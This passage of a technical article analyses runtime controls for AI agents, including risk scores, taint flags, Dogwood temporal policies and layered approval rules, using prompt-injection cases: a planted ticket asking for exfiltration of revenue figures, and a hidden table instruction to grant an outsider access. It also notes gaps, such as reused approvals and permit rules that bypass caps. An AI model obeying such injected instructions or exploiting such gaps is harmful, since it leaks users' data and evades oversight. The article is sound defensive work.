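None of these tests had people approve or refuse file writes because a summed score had reached a threshold. An experiment on this would need long coding sessions, some benign and some with an injection that leads to a harmful write. Some of the benign sessions would have to read the same web pages and confidential files as the attacked ones. Otherwise only attacked sessions would reach the threshold, and the score would look better than it is.

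The researchers would then assign sessions at random to one of three policies:

1. Fixed rules only, so that a person approves writes to protected files and nothing else.
2. The same fixed rules, plus approval requests when the score reaches the threshold.
3. The same fixed rules, plus an equal number of approval requests for writes chosen at random.

Without the random requests, a good result for the score would be hard to interpret, because people might stop more harmful writes simply by seeing more writes. The score is useful only if it is better than random selection at choosing which writes people see.

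All the approval requests would need the same layout, including the list of what the agent had read. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, people who saw the relevant history approved far fewer harmful requests. If only the requests triggered by the score showed that history, the effect of the layout would be mistaken for an effect of the score.

The main result would be the share of harmful writes that go through under each policy. The researchers should also report how many harmful writes each policy escalated and how many of those the reviewers refused. A policy could fail because it escalated the wrong writes or because reviewers approved harmful ones without reading them, and these failures need different remedies. False escalations, completed tasks and reviewing time would show the downsides of each policy.

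This would be a fairly large study. If 40% of harmful writes went through with random requests and 20% with the score, the researchers would need about 80 attacked sessions per policy, each with one harmful write, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the score lowered the share only to 30%, they would need about 350 sessions per policy.

Before a larger study, the developers of PRISM and ClawSentry could run a simpler test. Both systems already track a session's recent risk, so the developers could switch off that part alone and rerun the same cases. This would show, without human reviewers, whether the session's history changes which harmful calls the software stops. If the history made no difference even on attacks spread over many steps, there would be little reason to run the larger study with the same scoring method.

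## When is an exact rule about session history better than a score?

In the coding session, the agent's last write put a customer's name into `src/dates.py`. The policy held that write because a web page and a customer file had raised the score to 55. Instead of turning these two events into points, a policy can also record them as facts, such as "the agent has read a confidential file", and use an exact rule that defines which facts change the decision.

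Different exact rules treat the same three writes very differently:

| Rule | What it remembers | Step 2: fix the date code | Step 4: write a test, after the web page | Step 6: edit the date code, after the customer file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk score, threshold 50 | Total points | Allow | Allow | Ask |
| Taint flag | Whether outside content has come in | Allow | Ask | Ask |
| Three-capability rule | Whether the agent has read private data and untrusted content | Allow | Allow | Allow, or deny if the write counts as sending data out |
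| Document limits | Which files the agent created, and whether it has opened a confidential one | Deny | Allow, if the test is a new file | Deny |
| Permissions from the request | What the user asked for | Allow | Allow | Allow |

### What each rule protects against

The taint flag in tomo is the simplest of these rules. When it is set, writes and commands that would otherwise run freely need approval. Under tomo's default settings, the flag makes no difference to writes, because they already need approval. It matters when a user has set writes in general to "allow" to let the agent edit code without interruption. Setting the file-writing tool itself to "allow" looks similar, but it overrides the flag, so step 6 runs without approval.

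The flag guards against injected instructions but doesn't track confidential data. If the agent had read the customer file without going online, tomo would have let it write the customer's name into the code. None of tomo's published functions clears the flag, so after one web search, every later write in the session needs approval.

Omnigent's three-capability rule is meant to prevent data theft in sessions that combine private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out, which the programmer Simon Willison calls the "lethal trifecta". Sinha and colleagues describe the rule as keeping one flag for private data and one for untrusted content. Once both are set, it denies every outbound call for the rest of the session. In their demonstration, a customer's support ticket contained instructions to copy confidential revenue figures to an outside address, and the rule blocked the email.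 The rule allowed a reply to a request for a password-reset link because that request needed no private data.

Sinha and colleagues present the second ticket as evidence that the rule causes no false positives, but many honest tickets would trigger it. When a customer asks about an invoice, the agent reads an untrusted ticket and a private invoice before sending an outbound reply, so the rule denies the reply. Returning "ask" instead of denying the reply would suit a support desk better.

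The rule's result at step 6 depends on whether a person has classified writes to the project as outbound. If only emails and uploads count as outbound, the rule allows the write. It would block the agent from later pushing the code to a shared site, but it can't stop the programmer from pushing the code by hand. If writes to the project also count, the rule denies step 6, even for the corrected version without the customer's name.

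According to Zaharia and colleagues, Omnigent's Google Drive policy normally lets the agent change only documents it created in the same session, which protects older documents. Once the agent opens a confidential document, it can write only to confidential documents, so it can't change a non-confidential one even if it created it a minute earlier. This second limit is the "no write-down" rule from Bell-LaPadula, a classic security model in which information can't move from a more secret file to a less secret one.

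The Drive policy covers Google's documents, spreadsheets and slides. If it were applied to source code, its first limit would stop the bug fix at step 2, because `src/dates.py` already existed. The no-write-down rule would be more useful. It would stop step 6 even if the agent had never gone online, so it also covers honest mistakes. It would also block the harmless correction, but the agent could save its change as a patch in a confidential folder for the programmer to check and apply.

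A policy can also set fixed permissions for the agent based on the user's request. Sinha and Zaharia demonstrate this in *Permission isn't purpose* with an agent that checks the quality of a customer table. The table contains a hidden instruction to give an outside "auditor" access. The agent has a tool for granting access because other jobs require it, and without the policy it follows the instruction. When the declared purpose is to check data and post a summary, the policy lets the agent read the table, requires a person's approval before it posts the summary, and blocks it from granting access. The agent can draft such a policy from a plain-language description, but a person has to approve it.

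In *Contextual Agent Security*, Bagdasaryan (2025) proposes generating a policy for each task in a form people can verify. He argues that the same action can be right for one purpose and wrong for another. Whether an agent should delete an email, for example, depends on whether the user wants to clear out junk or erase something sensitive.

The programmer asked for a fix to the date code, so a policy based on the request allows step 6. Sinha and Zaharia acknowledge that a declared purpose restricts which actions run, but not what data passes through them. The policy could have kept the agent out of the customer file at step 5, but the bug concerned customers' dates of birth, so the programmer might well have allowed that read.

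### Temporal policies in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore

A team that wants a different combination can write its own rule. Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, AWS's service for running agents, uses the Dogwood language for its temporal policies. Dogwood extends Cedar, an AWS language whose rules can use only the current request. According to AWS, a Dogwood rule can test whether an event happened within a certain time, whether a condition has held since some event, and how many matching events there were or what they add up to.

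In plain words, a Dogwood rule for the coding session could look like this:

```
forbid  write_file
when    fetch_page succeeded within the last 24 hours
and     read_file succeeded on data/customers.csv
        within the last 24 hours
```

AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* contains an example with the same two-part condition, in which the two events can occur in either order. The rule allows step 4 and denies step 6. A condition can cover at most 24 hours, so if an agent keeps the same conversation open for two days, the rule stops restricting it even though the customer's details may still be in its context.

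AgentCore's temporal policies return only "allow" or "deny", so a team that wants a person to decide has to record the approval as an event in the session's history. The rule then permits a write only if there has been an approval and no write has finished since, so each approval covers one write. The rule also has to match the approval to the action. One AWS example permits a sale of shares only if an earlier approval names the same stock and number of shares. But the trading example in AWS's *Securing AI agents with temporal policies in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* checks only that someone has approved a trade, so the agent could use approval for a $30,000 trade to make a $50,000 one. For a file write, the approval should include the path and a hash of the new text.

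Other rule languages include the ask decision directly. *Customizable Runtime Enforcement for Safe and Reliable LLM Agents* (2025) introduces *AgentSpec* rules, each with a triggering event, a condition and a response. The response can be to ask the user or to make the agent re-examine its plan.

AgentCore's rules cover only calls that pass through its gateway, so they usually don't cover a coding agent's edits to local files. AWS has since released a local engine for the Dogwood language and a sandbox, Strands Box, that uses Dogwood.

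### What exact rules do better

An exact rule can name a dangerous combination that no set of points can pick out. Suppose an agent works for two clients, A and B. It may read A's files and write to A's folder, and likewise for B, but it should ask before carrying anything from one client to the other. Let reading A's files add *a* points and reading B's add *b*, and give writes to the two folders separate thresholds, θ_A and θ_B. The team needs:

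- a < θ_A, so that A's material can go into A's folder
- b ≥ θ_A, so that B's material can't go there without approval
- b < θ_B and a ≥ θ_B, for the same reasons in B's folder

The conditions for A's folder require *a* to be less than *b*, and those for B's folder require *b* to be less than *a*, so no points or thresholds satisfy both. An exact rule can be stated in one sentence: ask for approval if the agent has read one client's files and is writing to the other's folder.

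Exact rules also keep trivial events from adding up to a serious one. Routine calls don't trigger a rule about confidential files, however long the session lasts.

Some exact rules limit the harm itself. Brooker (2026), an engineer at AWS, gives the example of an agent that may issue one refund per order, for no more than the purchase price. The company knows the most it can lose on refunds, whatever instructions an attacker injects. A score with fixed points is just as predictable in one sense, since the coding policy never allows an unapproved write after two exposures. But that policy doesn't limit what the agent can do before the second exposure.

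Exact rules that depend on session history can't be checked as rigorously as rules that look at one request at a time. For single-request rules, AWS offers tools that can prove whether two Cedar policies are equivalent and whether a change grants any new permissions. According to InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026), these tools don't work on temporal conditions, which is why AWS made Dogwood a separate language.

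AWS Greenlight, a service in preview since December 2026, may recover some of it. Help Net Security's *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (2026) reports that the service flags conflicting rules and shows a team which recorded calls a proposed change would block. The article doesn't mention temporal conditions, so it is unclear how far the analysis extends to session history.

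The need for checking is real, because an exact rule can be exactly wrong. In a republished copy of AWS's trading example, three of the seven sample policies don't match their descriptions:

- One should take away the agent's write access after 15 minutes without contact from the human adviser. It says "unless" where it needs "when", so the agent can trade only if the adviser has been *absent* for 15 minutes.
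- One should cap the total value of trades at $60,000, but it adds up a field from price lookups instead of from trades.
- One should ensure that the agent trades only in the client's own portfolio, but it never looks at the portfolio number.

All three look plausible, and someone skimming them would probably miss the mistakes. The post also gives the expected decision for a few sample calls under each policy, and running those samples would expose the first error immediately. A wrong weight in a score is harder to notice because there is seldom an agreed right answer to compare it with.

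### When a threshold is an exact rule

In the coding session, a threshold of 50 means "ask after any two exposures", so a policy that counts exposures would make the same decisions. A team can rewrite any score as an exact rule if the score has only a few kinds of event, gives each a fixed number of points and doesn't decay. A team can also rewrite a taint flag as a score that gives outside content 50 points and everything else zero.

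For policies this small, the exact version is usually the better choice, because it makes the same decisions and needs no points.

Exact rules can include arithmetic. One example in AWS's authoring guide forbids a fourth transfer within five minutes, and another forbids the transfer that would bring the total to $3,000. Each rule adds up only one kind of thing, either transfers or dollars. A risk score adds web pages, confidential files and alerts together, so somebody has to decide how much weight each gets relative to the others.

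### What a score does better

Weighing different events on a common scale also makes a score useful. In the three-capability rule, one confidential file and one web page set both flags, and forty more of each change nothing. Separate counts of files and pages would catch that repetition but could still miss a combination of small amounts.

Flags also treat a team's lunch rota and its merger plans alike if both are marked private. The team can add levels, but the number of cases grows quickly. With five kinds of event, each absent, minor, moderate or serious, there are 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations. Many would share a decision, so the team wouldn't need 1,024 rules, but it would still have to consider where the boundaries between decisions lie. A score needs only 15 weights, one for each level of each kind of event, not counting absent, but the team has to accept that a minor event of one kind always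 counts for the same amount of another.

Uncertain detectors are a stronger reason to use a score. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 2% of harmless texts, its errors are independent, and an ordinary session reads 60 texts. If one alert sets a permanent flag, about 70% of harmless sessions end up restricted. If each alert instead adds 15 points and the threshold is 50, a session is restricted only after four alerts, which happens in about 3% of harmless sessions. However, a real injection that causes a single alert doesn't trigger the restriction either.

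If every alert adds the same number of points, the exact rule "ask after four alerts" would do the same job as a score. A score is better when the detector outputs a confidence level with each alert, because a strong alert can then add 40 points and a weak one 5.

Decay is difficult to copy with an exact rule. A rule with a time limit counts an event in full until the limit passes and then not at all, whereas a decaying score gives more weight to recent events. Suppose each alert adds 20 points, the total halves every 20 calls, and the threshold is 50. Three alerts spaced five calls apart reach the threshold, but three spaced nine calls apart don't. One alert followed 17 calls later by two in a row just reaches it. A rule that triggers on three alerts within 10 calls misses this last case. Widening the period to 18 calls catches it, but also catches the alerts spaced nine calls apart.

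This advantage applies only to suspicion and activity. For exposure, which shouldn't fade, a permanent flag works better.

### Putting the rules in layers

The two methods work well together if each handles what it is good at. Fixed prohibitions, such as those for git hooks, come first. Exact rules about the session's history come next, and a score covers what remains:

```
on proposed_write(call, session):
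    if the target is protected:                  deny
    if the user's request rules the write out:   deny
    if the session has read confidential data
       and the target is not confidential:       ask
    if suspicion and activity score >= 50:       ask
    otherwise:                                   allow
```

At step 6, the third test holds the write regardless of the score, because the agent has read the customer file and `src/dates.py` isn't confidential. Step 4 still goes through, as it did under the original policy, but a team can stop it by adding a taint flag.

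The score in this version includes no points for exposure. If it did, two web pages would still trigger a request at 60 points, even though the team decided when writing the exact rules that web pages alone don't justify one. The score now counts only detector alerts, repeated refusals and unusual bursts of activity, which exact rules handle badly. Du and colleagues' tests of RATION offer some support for this division, since most of the protection came from exact limits.

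If the strictest decision always wins, as it does in ai-tool-guard, the order of the layers doesn't affect the outcome, only which reason comes up first and how much work the software does. In other systems, the way rules combine can let a request get past a layer that should stop it. Under the model AWS describes, a request goes ahead if a "permit" rule applies and no "forbid" rule does, so any one permit is enough. AWS's trading example uses permits for its restrictions. A trade below $25,000 satisfies the approval policy without anyone's approval, and that permit alone lets it through. The agent could keep making such trades after passing the $60,000 cap, even if the cap added up the right numbers. Each restriction has to be a "forbid" rule to hold regardless of the others.

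### Are layered decisions harder to explain?

One objection to a policy with three layers is that nobody will understand why it made a particular decision. AWS sets the sensible standard that people should find the policies easier to reason about than the agent's behaviour.

When the policy holds a write, checking exact rules before the score usually makes the explanation better. A programmer who reads "This session has read `data/customers.csv`, and `src/dates.py` is not confidential" knows what to look for in the diff. "Score: 55" doesn't help with that, and if the score decays, even a list of the events behind it has to show how much each one has faded. But because the score is checked last, fewer decisions have to be explained by it. If several rules apply to the same write, the request should list them all. Otherwise the agent may fix one problem and then run into the next.

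AWS's *Control agent behaviors and cost beyond a single action* claims that the company's logs let a reviewer see why a policy blocked a call. The reason is easy to see when a "forbid" rule applies. But when AgentCore denies a trade because no "permit" rule applied, the cause could be an old price, a missing approval or an approval that an earlier trade had already used. A useful message would have to list the conditions that failed.

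It is even harder to explain why a harmful write got through, because every layer had to allow it. Software can make this manageable by logging the state of each layer with every decision. tomo does this on a small scale, logging each decision with the reason for it and whether the session was tainted at the time. After an incident, someone can search for every write that ran without approval in a tainted session and find the setting that overrode the taint flag.

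The objection is strongest when a team tries to predict what a new rule will do alongside the existing ones. Replaying old sessions and planted attacks with one layer switched off at a time is more reliable than reading the rules, which AWS's trading example shows is a poor way to find out. The replays show which decisions each layer changes. If switching off the score changes none of them, the team can delete it and have one less layer to explain.
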